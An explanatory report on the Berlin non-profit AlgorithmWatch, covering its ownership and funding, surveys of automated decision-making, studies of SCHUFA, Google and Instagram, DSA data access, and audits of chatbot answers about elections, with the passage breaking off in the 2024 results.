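# AlgorithmWatch and its work on automated decisions, online platforms and the EU AI Act

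## What is AlgorithmWatch, and who runs and pays for it?

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, with a sister organisation in Zurich. It investigates how public authorities and companies use algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) in dealing with people, publishes the results and presses lawmakers to act on them. It wants algorithms and AI to strengthen "justice, human rights, democracy, and sustainability", and does not oppose the technology as such. Much of its recent work concerns two European Union laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 makes very large online platforms and search engines assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and give researchers data. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk.

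### Automated decision-making and three surveys

Automated decision-making (ADM) means the use of software to make, prepare or recommend decisions about people, from credit scores to police patrols. AlgorithmWatch chose this term over "artificial intelligence" early on. Its first survey of Europe, *Automating Society 2019* (2019), explains that "AI" has no agreed boundary and that "intelligence" suggests a machine has intentions. Most definitions of AI also exclude simple software, such as a risk score built from a few fixed rules, which can still have a major effect on someone's life.

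The survey's definition of an ADM system includes the decision-making model, the algorithm that turns the model into code, the data, and the political and economic circumstances in which someone decides to buy and use the system. Its example is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. One can ask which data SyRI used and whether its model was biased, but also why the government wanted it, which inspecting the code would not settle. The problem may have been too complex to tackle otherwise, austerity may have left too few case workers, or politicians may have wanted to push poor people into low-paid jobs. *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), the second survey of Europe, reports that a court in The Hague halted SyRI in February 2020 for violating the European Convention on Human Rights.

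For the first survey, contributors in 12 EU member states looked for public debates, proposed rules, oversight bodies and systems already in use. AlgorithmWatch worked on the survey with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation whose reframetech project counts more than 60 case studies in it. In Finland, the contributors found a company that asked job applicants for the passwords to their private email accounts, scanned their messages and drew up personality profiles. Each contributor had about five days, which left no time for freedom of information requests or for pursuing companies and authorities that refused to answer.

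The German survey, the *Atlas der Automatisierung*, followed in April 2019. Matzat (2019) explains that his team first listed groups who might lose access to public services or rights because of their age, sex, origin or status. It then looked for where those groups encounter software, for instance at a public authority, and listed the products in use there. The team scored each entry by considering whether the system only recommends or also acts, who operates it, what damage it could do and whether people can appeal. AlgorithmWatch's *Introduction* to the Atlas puts the accompanying database at about 150 entries, including regulations and organisations as well as software. Most of the information came from literature and the internet, and AlgorithmWatch no longer updates the database.

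Some of the German cases show how many people a system's errors can affect. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees used software to guess asylum seekers' language of origin from voice recordings. About 20 per cent of the results were wrong at first, and perhaps 15 per cent later, by the office's own account. The office had used the procedure about 6,000 times by mid-November 2018, so even the lower rate would imply some 900 wrong results, each bearing on whether officials believed an applicant. At Berlin's Südkreuz station, police tested face recognition with a false alarm rate of about 0.7 per cent. With 90,000 passengers a day, it would flag some 600 innocent people daily, as the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club pointed out. At the employment agency, at least 12,500 people had access to a tool that calculates a jobseeker's chances on the labour market, but Matzat and his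 team could not find out how it calculated them, let alone its error rate.

By October 2020, the European survey had added Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland, bringing it to 16 countries and more than 100 use cases, according to *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, 2020). Face recognition, almost absent a year earlier, had spread to schools, stadiums, airports and casinos. In Britain, an algorithm assigned school-leavers' grades after the pandemic stopped their exams. Thousands of grades were lower than expected, and the government dropped the algorithm after protests. Secrecy had hardly changed, and Poland even threatened up to five years in prison for disclosing the algorithms and risk indicators of a system that detects bank accounts used for illegal activities.

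The survey also includes cases in which ADM helped. Estonia pays family benefits without waiting for parents to apply. A Portuguese system reportedly cut prescription fraud by 80 per cent in one year. Chiusi and colleagues credit Spain's VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, with helping to protect many women, though they call it far from perfect. They still concluded that clear benefits were rare and that the vast majority of uses tended to put people at risk. That conclusion goes further than their method allows, because they collected cases rather than drawing a sample, and without a register of such systems nobody could know what share of them does harm. Part of the growth since 2019 must also reflect the four extra countries. The finding on secrecy is firmer, because the researchers ran into secrecy themselves in country after country.

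### Founders and owners

Four people started AlgorithmWatch as an initiative: the journalists Matthias Spielkamp and Lorenz Matzat, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, and Lorena Jaume-Palasí. An early AlgorithmWatch web page names all four. *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, the media scholar Bruns's (2025) notes on a talk by Spielkamp, traces the idea to a report by Nick Diakopoulos that called on journalists to investigate the power of algorithms. Conventional newsrooms had little money for such work, and academic research was slow, so the founders saw room for an organisation funded by philanthropy that would use the tools of data journalism.

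They worked unpaid at first and went public in 2016 at re:publica, a conference on digital society, with a manifesto on automated decision-making. The legal entity, AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH, followed in 2017, so the organisation has two founding dates. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* gives the later one.

By the time of the early web page, only Matzat and Spielkamp ran the company, and in 2022 AlgorithmWatch named just those two as its founders, leaving out Zweig and Jaume-Palasí. Matzat withdrew from daily business in March 2022 and left altogether in 2024 to concentrate on a new media company. Christina Elmer, a professor of digital and data journalism at TU Dortmund University, became a shareholder in 2022. Angela Müller, a doctor of law who had worked for the Zurich organisation since 2021, became a shareholder in February 2024, as AlgorithmWatch (2024) announced.

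That Zurich organisation is AlgorithmWatch CH. Spielkamp founded it and is its president. Müller is its executive director and also sits on the executive board in Berlin, where she shares responsibility for strategy, policy work and investigations, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders*. The public sees one organisation with two offices, but the two are legally separate, since the Berlin company states that it has no legal links with any other organisation and holds no shares in one. In 2022 the Swiss organisation had three staff and the Berlin one had 25. The Swiss staff do much of the same work in Switzerland as their colleagues do in Germany. They have built a database of algorithmic systems in use in Switzerland, and Müller has testified before the Swiss parliament.

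The Berlin company is a gGmbH, a limited company with charitable status, so its owners control it but have no claim on its profits. AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) lists rounded stakes of 50 per cent for Spielkamp and 25 per cent each for Elmer and Müller. Spielkamp holds 12,503 of the 25,005 one-euro shares, one more than the other two hold together.

Spielkamp is also the sole managing director. A supervisory board of three unpaid members oversees him: the law professor Katharina de la Durantaye, who took the chair in November 2025, her predecessor Steffen Wenzel, and Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former federal minister. According to the auditor's report, Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung GmbH's *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2025* (2026), the board may demand any information and inspect any business document,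 and it examines the accounts each year. But the shareholders appoint and dismiss both the board's members and the managing director, and Spielkamp is one of the two shareholders. It is therefore less clear whether the board could act on any problems it found in how he runs AlgorithmWatch.

### Where the money comes from

Grants made up 96 per cent of AlgorithmWatch's income in 2025, up from 88 per cent in 2024. The audited accounts for the two years compare as follows.

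| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | €2,054,196 | €2,010,861 |
| Grants | €1,804,685 | €1,928,193 |
| Donations | €91,614 | €35,379 |
| Staff costs | €1,047,377 | €1,365,932 |
| Average number of staff | 21.5 | 27 |
| Result for the year | €340,658 surplus | €10,026 loss |
| Unspent grants at year end | €737,168 | €383,605 |

Donations fell from roughly €50,000 to €35,000. The reported drop is larger because the 2024 figure includes about €42,000 that donors had given in 2023, according to a footnote in AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024*. The growth in staff deserves more attention, since staff costs rose by 30 per cent while income fell slightly and unspent grants shrank by almost half. Reserves of about €604,000 would cover three and a half months of spending at the 2025 level, which is reasonable but not enough to keep paying 27 people if a large funder left.

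Four funders each supplied more than a tenth of AlgorithmWatch's budget in 2025. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), AlgorithmWatch's entry in the official German register of lobbyists, lists the sums in bands of €10,000. The federal ministry for education, family affairs, senior citizens, women and youth gave the most, between €420,001 and €430,000, through the "Demokratie leben" programme, which supports democracy projects. The Alfred Landecker Foundation and the Schöpflin Stiftung gave between €270,001 and €280,000 each, and Stiftung Mercator gave between €230,001 and €240,000. Together the four supplied about 60 per cent of the year's income.

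Public money has become a more prominent part of AlgorithmWatch's funding. In 2019 the organization said it was funded by private foundations and individual donors, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung paid for part of its basic structure. By 2022 its list of funders included the federal research and environment ministries and the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. In 2025 a ministry provided about a fifth of AlgorithmWatch's budget.

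This is an awkward position for a watchdog of governments, and the evidence on how it affects the work is mixed. AlgorithmWatch still opposes the federal government. Its register entry lists a campaign against proposed biometric surveillance powers for the federal police. In October 2025, a year in which it took money from another ministry, it sent the digital ministry an 11-page statement on the German law that puts the AI Act into effect. However, neither dispute was with the part of the government that funds it, so they are only a mild test of its independence.

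Funders are more likely to influence AlgorithmWatch's choice of subjects than its findings. Most of the grants are tied to projects with a set topic and end date. The ministry's grant alone equals the average cost of about eight employees, and a change in the political mood could end it. Bruns reports that Spielkamp is concerned that funding for organisations like his is coming under pressure, and that he wants more varied sources. But in 2025, according to the auditor's report, AlgorithmWatch raised substantial sums for running the organisation itself, which let it pay staff beyond the end of a single project.

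AlgorithmWatch's safeguards consist mainly of disclosure. It has signed a transparency commitment run by Transparency International Germany, under which it publishes its accounts and names every funder that provides more than ten per cent of its income. It also pays voluntarily for an audit. The auditors raised no objections to the 2025 accounts, but they were not asked to check whether each project's money was spent as intended. In *Corporate Donations*, AlgorithmWatch reserves the right to refuse or refund gifts from companies that could impair its independence, though companies are not its main source of money.

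AlgorithmWatch asks others for complete registers, but its own disclosures have two gaps. On its transparency page, it states that it belongs to no other organisation, while the Lobbyregister lists four memberships, including one in F5, an alliance of five digital rights groups. In the notes to its accounts, it attributes all its grants to foundations and other non-profit organisations and does not mention the ministry. Neither gap suggests concealment, since the missing facts are public elsewhere.

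### From evidence to advocacy

AlgorithmWatch gathers evidence on how systems behave, uses it to make recommendations, and lobbies for them. An early example is its 2020 survey, which found secrecy everywhere and demanded that EU states be legally required to keep public registers of the automated decision-making systems their authorities use. Journalists, a technical research team set up in 2024 and a policy team now share this work. The researchers have used data donations, in which volunteers hand over what a service shows them, and have asked chatbots thousands of questions about elections. The policy team takes the results to ministries and parliaments, and campaigned on the AI Act.

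AlgorithmWatch spends little on lobbying. For 2025 it declared spending of between €30,001 and €40,000 and the equivalent of half a full-time post, spread over seven people. The German register covers only lobbying of the federal parliament and government, so these figures exclude work in Brussels. An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that an organisation with demands to make also chooses what to investigate. Readers can guard against that only if AlgorithmWatch publishes its methods in enough detail for others to check.

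Since 2023 AlgorithmWatch has also run a fellowship in algorithmic accountability reporting, which pays and coaches outside journalists to investigate ADM. In 2024 it supported eight journalists from seven countries, including Poland, Turkey and Finland, with a stipend of €7,200. One recruited volunteers to find out how a distributor stocked vending machines in different parts of Basel. Several worked with the news agency Agence France-Presse on banks that close customers' accounts automatically, and the Spanish newspaper El País published findings. The fellowship also produced a report on the financial exclusion of Turkish political refugees, which the European Banking Authority later cited, according to the *Annual Report 2024*. A new group of fellows started in December 2025 and will research surveillance and discrimination.

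The workplace was one of AlgorithmWatch's first subjects. Since 2018 it has studied algorithmic management (the use of software to recruit, direct and assess employees) and how it affects German works councils' right to a say in company decisions. Studies in 2023 called for workers to have more control over such systems.

AlgorithmWatch took up the environmental impact of AI as a second subject with its SustAIn project, which in January 2022 proposed criteria for judging the sustainability of AI systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Publications* lists *The AI Climate Hoax*, a June 2026 report on greenwashing by large technology companies. In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch and the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory revealed that the European Commission had copied an amendment proposed by Microsoft and an industry group into its policy on data centres, which keeps the energy and water use of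 individual sites secret.

AlgorithmWatch's journalists have traced the public money behind border surveillance technology. The German television programme ZDF Magazin Royale presented that research to millions of viewers in 2024, and a 2025 post on AlgorithmWatch's blog argued that the EU spends heavily on border technology without knowing what it gets. In August 2020, AlgorithmWatch published a separate survey on the pandemic, covering the same 16 countries as that year's main report. According to Fair Trials, it mapped contact-tracing apps, QR codes for checking in to public places and the analysis of population data. A follow-up on automated responses to COVID-19 appeared in December 2021.

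## How does it test systems it cannot see inside, and how have companies responded?

AlgorithmWatch rarely gets to see the code or internal data of the systems it investigates, so it relies on outside audits, in which researchers collect a system's outputs and infer how it behaves. Many services show each user something different, so what one researcher sees is not enough. AlgorithmWatch has often relied on data donated by volunteers to study these services.

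### The 2017 Google study

Before the German election of September 2017, there was much talk of "filter bubbles", in which personalised results only confirm what people already believe. AlgorithmWatch and computer scientists at TU Kaiserslautern set out to measure how much Google's results differed between people. Six state media regulators commissioned the project, and Spiegel Online helped to recruit volunteers. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) describes the method and the results.

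Volunteers installed a plug-in in their Chrome or Firefox browser. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians. It copied the first page of results and sent it to a central server. It also sent the user's approximate location, the browser language, whether the user was logged in to Google, and an ID that let the researchers follow one browser over time without knowing whose it was. Because every browser searched for the same names at the same hours, differences in the results could not come from what people typed.

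People installed the plug-in 4,384 times, but much of the data was unusable. The first Firefox version, for instance, gave all its users the same ID, so the researchers dropped its data and lost 34 per cent of the links from Google Search. After cleaning the data, they had more than 580,000 result lists for the five weeks before the election, from 1,705 users of Google Search and 1,550 users of Google News.

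They then compared the lists in pairs. Lists for politicians had about nine links, of which two users shared between 7.2 and 8.1 on average. For parties, they shared only 4.7 to 7.0, largely because Google showed people the websites of local branches. Two lists for the Greens differed by 3.1 links on average, but by only 1.0 without the regional pages. The few lists that looked very different mostly belonged to people who seemed to use Google in another language. For example, a user in France who searched for "AfD", the German far-right party, also got a link to the French development agency.

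Krafft and colleagues concluded that Google was not creating isolated filter bubbles. That conclusion is limited because the study's search terms were the names of parties and politicians, which lead to an obvious set of pages, such as the official website, Wikipedia, Facebook and the large newspapers. Google has far more room to personalise results when supporters or opponents search about migration or taxes in their own words, and the study included no searches of that kind.

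Another limit is that the volunteers chose to take part, and many presumably heard of the project through Spiegel Online, so they may have been rather alike. Similar people could get similar results even from a search engine that personalises heavily. Krafft and colleagues accept that the sample was not representative but doubt that a better one would change much, since even English-language users in different countries got very similar lists. This is fair evidence against strong personalisation in searches for these names in those weeks, but not in Google searches generally. The researchers considered social networks more prone to filter bubbles, but could not practically collect political posts from them without also collecting private ones.

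### OpenSCHUFA

SCHUFA is a private company that stores data on about 68 million people in Germany and sells scores predicting how reliably they will pay their bills. Banks, phone companies and online shops use the scores, but SCHUFA keeps the formula secret. In early 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, started OpenSCHUFA to find out how SCHUFA calculates the scores.

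The organisers asked people to request a free copy of their SCHUFA record, which came by post, and to photograph and upload it. More than 30,000 people requested their records, but only about a tenth uploaded anything. To protect participants' privacy, the organisers had not collected email addresses, so they could not send reminders, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019). Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 records, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*.

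The journalists found people with rather poor scores whose records contained no missed payments or other negative entries. Older people, women and those who seldom moved house tended to score better. In almost a quarter of the records, SCHUFA held at most three pieces of information about the person, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany. SCHUFA also used several versions of its scores at the same time. In one case, versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent, so a customer's rating could depend on which version the bank bought.

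The foundation went too far in concluding that the scoring procedure was "broken". A credit score is a forecast, and someone who has always paid can still resemble people who often do not. The trade journal bank und markt noted in *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018) that young men do get into excessive debt more often than others. To show that the scores were wrong, the journalists would have needed to know who later failed to pay, which a single copy of someone's record cannot show. The finding about versions is stronger because it compares two scores for the same person.

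SCHUFA had attacked the project from the start. In a February 2018 statement, which bank und markt reprinted in *Wer die Scoreformel offenlegen will, leistet Vorschub für Missbrauch und Betrug* (2018), SCHUFA argued that publishing the formula would help fraudsters and that the Federal Court of Justice had recognised it as a trade secret in 2014. It also warned people against sending their financial details to strangers, and noted that AlgorithmWatch took money from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, which SCHUFA linked to the corporate group that owns a competing credit agency. That funding was worth disclosing, but it did not change what the records contained.

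After the results came out, SCHUFA objected that the sample covered only 0.0042 per cent of the people in its files. This is a weak argument, because a random sample of 2,000 gives percentages to within about two points, however large the population. But the donors were not a random sample, which is a more serious problem. The foundation admitted that they came mainly from certain social groups, and bank und markt suspected that people with poor scores were more likely to take part. The organisers had planned to correct for this by appealing to the missing groups. But after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA put less information in the free records, which made new donations useless for the project.

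Courts and lawmakers have since changed some of what OpenSCHUFA complained about. In December 2023 the EU's highest court restricted credit scoring (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). If a score largely decides whether someone gets a contract, it now counts as an automated decision, and the person can demand that a human review it. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's explanations back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). In one of them, SCHUFA had sent a single bank probabilities of payment for the same man that ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, with no explanation. The lawyer Clemens Pfitzer explains that consumers no longer need to prove exactly how a score led to a refusal, only that the refusal came soon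 after SCHUFA sent the score (*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, 2026).

A new section of Germany's data protection act, § 37a, followed on 20 November 2026. It bars the use of age, sex, names, account movements and address data in scores, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026). Germany's data protection authorities say in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that the section applies directly only to automated decisions, but that companies should also take its lists into account when they use scores in other ways.

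SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026. It uses twelve criteria, down from 250, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not among them, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026). Age can still matter indirectly, since one criterion is how long someone has had their oldest credit card. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes complaints from people who say they lost points for moving house or changing provider, and from a 22-year-old whose short history counted against him. The federation picked out striking cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. The old scores remain in use. About a quarter of the companies that bought them had switched by the time SCHUFA described the changeover, and the rest have until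 the end of 2028.

It is hard to establish how much OpenSCHUFA contributed to this. The day after the results appeared, the consumer minister, Katarina Barley, called on SCHUFA to be more transparent, but the court rulings came from lawsuits that individuals had brought.

### A controlled test of image labelling

The OpenSCHUFA journalists could see that young men scored worse, but could not tell whether their age or sex was the cause. A controlled comparison can answer that kind of question because the researcher changes only one input and checks whether the output changes.

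In April 2020 the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision, a service that labels images automatically. It gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. AlgorithmWatch's *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* reports that the label changed to "tool" when he laid a light tint over the hand. Google apologised and now shows the label "gun" only when the software's confidence score is very high. The company also said that it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*.

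The test shows that changing the colour of the hand was enough to change this picture's label. It does not show how often that happens, and the tint may also have altered the contrast between the hand and the thermometer. A later experiment suggests that the fault affected more than one label. Kayser-Bril ran cartoon characters through the same service, and in most cases adding a dark tint to their skin was enough for it to label them as animals. He reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that Google again called the result "unacceptable".

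Such tests are cheap and other people can repeat them, but they work only where researchers can choose the input. AlgorithmWatch could do this with Google Vision and later with chatbots such as Bing Chat, but not with an Instagram feed, which depends on whom a person follows and what they have liked.

### Instagram and the dispute with Facebook

On 3 March 2020 AlgorithmWatch therefore went back to data donation and asked Instagram users to install a browser add-on. About 1,500 people did so over the next 14 months, but the project's best-known result comes from the first few months and is based on data from only 26 of them.

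AlgorithmWatch and the European Data Journalism Network tested whether Instagram favours pictures that show bare skin. Volunteers installed an add-on and followed a few accounts from a list of people who use Instagram for their business, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion or beauty. At regular intervals the add-on opened each volunteer's feed and recorded which of those people's posts appeared near the top. Google Vision then labelled the pictures. If bare skin made no difference to what Instagram showed, such pictures should make up the same share of what volunteers saw as of what the accounts had posted. Kira Schacht's *Undress or fail* (2020), the project's method paper, reports that the two shares differed.

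| Pictures | Share of posts published | Share of posts seen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in underwear or bikinis | 13.3% | 20.8% | +56% |
| Bare-chested men | 7.0% | 9.5% | +35% |
| Any picture Google Vision rated "racy" | 38.5% | 48.3% | +25% |

In *Undress or fail*, the article for the public, Kayser-Bril uses a slightly different selection of 1,737 posts by 37 people. He reports increases of 54 per cent for women and 28 per cent for men. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60 per cent less likely to appear.

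The gap is large, but less certain than the article suggests. A few volunteers supplied most of the data, so their tastes strongly affect the result. Among volunteers with enough data for a separate analysis, about a third did not show the pattern, as Schacht acknowledges, though Kayser-Bril calls them "a small minority". The volunteers also saw the same posts repeatedly, nearly six times each on average, and the significance test treats every sighting as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Google Vision's errors matter less here because they affect both the posts published and the posts seen.

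Facebook, which owned Instagram, replied that the research was "flawed in a number of ways" and that it ranks posts by users' interests, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". Instagram repeated the denial in public on 16 June 2020, as DesignTAXI reported. Both sides could be partly right. If people linger longer on pictures of bare skin, a system that ranks posts by expected interest will favour them without any rule about swimwear, and the effect is much the same for someone who has to pose in a bikini to reach customers. Kayser-Bril found a Facebook patent that mentions a person's "state of undress" as something the company could use to predict interest, though the patent does not prove that Instagram did so.

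AlgorithmWatch's second study, with the Dutch media NOS, Pointer and De Groene Amsterdammer, looked at politicians' posts. It concluded that Instagram probably favours pictures of faces and pushes down pictures containing text. If so, a politician who posts a portrait would reach more people than one who posts a written argument. Facebook denied this too. In March 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that it had found "a number of issues" with the method but did not list them, so outsiders cannot judge whether its criticism was sound.

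In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said that the add-on broke Instagram's terms of service, which forbid automated data collection, and that the company would have to move to "more formal engagement" unless AlgorithmWatch resolved the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as "a thinly veiled threat". On 13 July it ended the project and deleted its data, leaving only anonymised copies with its media partners, because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. It went public in August, after Facebook had shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising.

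Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* quotes the company's denial, "We did not threaten to sue them." Facebook also said it had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times so that the research could continue within its terms. The two accounts differ mainly over what Facebook meant by "more formal engagement". The phrase is not an explicit threat to sue, but a small non-profit had good reason to read it as one.

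The privacy dispute is harder to settle. Facebook argued that the volunteers' feeds contained pictures of other people who had not agreed to take part, and that collecting them violated the GDPR. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing what Instagram had already shown them, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival, which anyone could check in the published code. Immediate deletion greatly reduces the risk to those people, but it does not fully answer Facebook's legal objection, because under the GDPR receiving personal data already counts as processing and needs a legal basis.

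Facebook had some reason for caution after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app harvested the data of users' friends. But its privacy argument is less convincing given the New York case, where it cited a US Federal Trade Commission order as a reason for acting and the commission publicly called that claim "inaccurate". Facebook could also have told AlgorithmWatch which changes would make the add-on acceptable, but neither side's public account mentions any such changes.

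By then AlgorithmWatch and several partners had started DataSkop, a data donation project on YouTube's recommendations. But SCHUFA and Facebook had shown that a company can easily cut off this kind of research by putting less in its records or enforcing its terms of service.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

AlgorithmWatch was already asking for a legal right to data before the dispute. In a June 2020 study, it rejected Facebook's argument that platforms cannot share data without harming privacy. That September, it proposed to the European Commission that independent institutions act as intermediaries and manage researchers' access to platform data. It wanted journalists and civil society organisations to benefit as well as academics.

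Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers some access to platform data. Academic researchers can apply to a national regulator, which may order a very large platform to give them internal data. Article 40(12) provides a simpler route to data already public on a platform, such as posts and accounts. Researchers apply directly to the company and must show, among other things, that they are studying a systemic risk, meaning a risk that a very large service poses to society. Non-profit organisations such as AlgorithmWatch can use this route, but the company decides on each request, and applicants it rejects have to complain to the authorities.

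AlgorithmWatch used Article 40(12) to look for "nudification" tools, which are apps and websites that use AI to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. *Let’s Stop Nudification Apps Together!* explains that AlgorithmWatch collects reports from the public and is building software to detect posts and accounts advertising the tools, so that it can report them to the platforms. In June 2025 it began requesting data on X, Facebook, Instagram and the app stores of Apple and Google.

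Oliver Marsh, who leads AlgorithmWatch's technical research, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the companies' responses varied widely. Apple and Google gave access fairly readily, and early tests found few obvious nudification tools in their app stores. Meta, Facebook's parent company, offers access only under burdensome rules, some of which make it harder for researchers to report harmful content they find. It blocks searches for words like "nudify" and is suing one company that advertised such a tool, but other researchers still found the problem widespread on its platforms.

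X refused, saying AlgorithmWatch had not shown how its research related to a systemic risk in the EU. That is hard to reconcile with the DSA, which lists harm "in relation to gender-based violence" among those risks. X had also rejected many other researchers in the same words. AlgorithmWatch complained through X's online form on 23 July 2025 and later wrote to individual employees, but got no answer. Its staff could still find offending accounts by hand, some with hundreds of followers and names that advertised the service, but without the data they could not measure how many such accounts there were or how far their posts spread. When staff reported a post asking whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, X told them it broke no rules.

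In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh welcomed the fine but called it hesitant after such long-running violations. Soon afterwards, X's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by producing pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis. AlgorithmWatch still had no data from X when Marsh wrote about the scandal. In 2026 the EU agreed to ban sexualised deepfakes through an amendment to the AI Act.

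## What did its tests of chatbots and AI search summaries on elections find?

AlgorithmWatch began testing AI answers about elections in 2023, when chatbots connected to search engines were new and often got basic facts wrong. Its later studies found fewer errors in some products, and by 2026 the organization was mainly examining when Google shows voters AI-written summaries, which sources they use and how they are worded.

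### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 and later renamed it Copilot. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with the Bing search engine, so it could look things up and write answers with links. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested the chatbot before the October 2023 elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. Their *Generative AI and elections* (2023) gives the full results.

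Academics and journalists helped draw up questions about how to vote, who was standing, what the polls showed and what the parties wanted. The team wrote 3,515 prompts in several languages but could use only 867, because Microsoft's CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors) kept interrupting the collection. It asked many of the 867 more than once between 21 August and 2 October and obtained 5,759 conversations, each with one question and one answer. Every conversation started in a new browser with a Swiss or German internet address and no user history.

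Thirteen people then sorted 1,374 of the conversations into three categories. An answer with any false information, plausible or absurd, counted as a factual error. An answer without errors counted as evasive if Bing Chat refused, answered a different question, objected to the question or warned that its information might be incomplete. The remaining answers counted as accurate.

Of the answers, 420 contained errors (31 per cent), 538 were evasive (39 per cent) and 416 were accurate (30 per cent). One passage of the report swaps the figures for errors and accuracy, but its chart and its counts by language match the figures given here. Half of the 836 answers that were not evasive contained an error.

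| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With errors | Errors among non-evasive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 50% |

When Bing Chat gave a straight answer, it was wrong about equally often in French and German, and twice as often as in English, which is not an official language in any of the three places. The error column shows a lower figure for French than for German only because Bing Chat evaded most of the French questions.

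Many of the errors concerned simple facts. In answers about Hesse, Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. On 12 September it put the Free Voters, a party in Bavaria's government, at 4 per cent in the polls, when forecasts gave them 12 to 17 per cent, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*. Other answers were made up. Asked about the latest scandal involving the party's leader, Hubert Aiwanger, Bing Chat described a flyer with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The real scandal was about an antisemitic leaflet he had allegedly handed out at school. Another answer falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a lobby group, financed by drug companies, to promote legalising cannabis products. Bing Chat also attributed wrong poll numbers to news outlets that had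 reported the right ones.

AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of its questions in early October. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers, that Bing Chat now relied on the top search results, and that users could choose a more precise mode. In a later retest, the researchers repeated the six questions by hand and added 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Bing Chat now gave correct polls for Bavaria and an accurate description of the Aiwanger scandal. It had previously suggested extremist channels on the messaging service Telegram, but now declined to recommend any. But it still got Swiss candidates wrong, and two of three answers about alleged corruption were made up. The report's summary concludes that "little had changed". That is too harsh, because answers to three of the six questions had clearly improved. The retest does support the narrower criticism that Microsoft had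 dealt with individual topics and not the general problem.

The 31 per cent figure is less exact than it looks. Most answers had only one coder, who asked a colleague only when in doubt, and the report gives no measure of how often two coders agreed. The coding was also strict, since an answer that a Swiss election would "probably" take place in 2023 counted as an error. Nine frequently repeated questions produced 372 of the 1,374 answers, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result noticeably. The wording of some questions also made errors more likely. For example, asking why there are allegations of corruption against a named politician assumes that such allegations exist.

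Microsoft's recommendation of the precise mode is a weaker objection, because the researchers used the default "Balanced" setting, which most people presumably left alone. A bigger uncertainty is how voters phrase their questions. Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), from the media regulator of a German state, notes that research on chatbots has used almost only idealised prompts, although the answers depend heavily on the wording. AlgorithmWatch also had no data on how many voters asked Bing Chat about the elections. The study is good evidence that Bing Chat was unreliable, but it cannot show that the chatbot's answers affected any votes.

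### The 2024 state elections

A year later, AlgorithmWatch ran a much larger test with the company CASM Technology. It covered the state elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024 and in Brandenburg on 22 September. The team put 817 prompts to Copilot, Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and collected 598,717 responses between 29 July and 30 September. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports very different error rates:

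- Copilot's answers contained clear errors in about 5 to 10 per cent of cases, not counting the questions it blocked.
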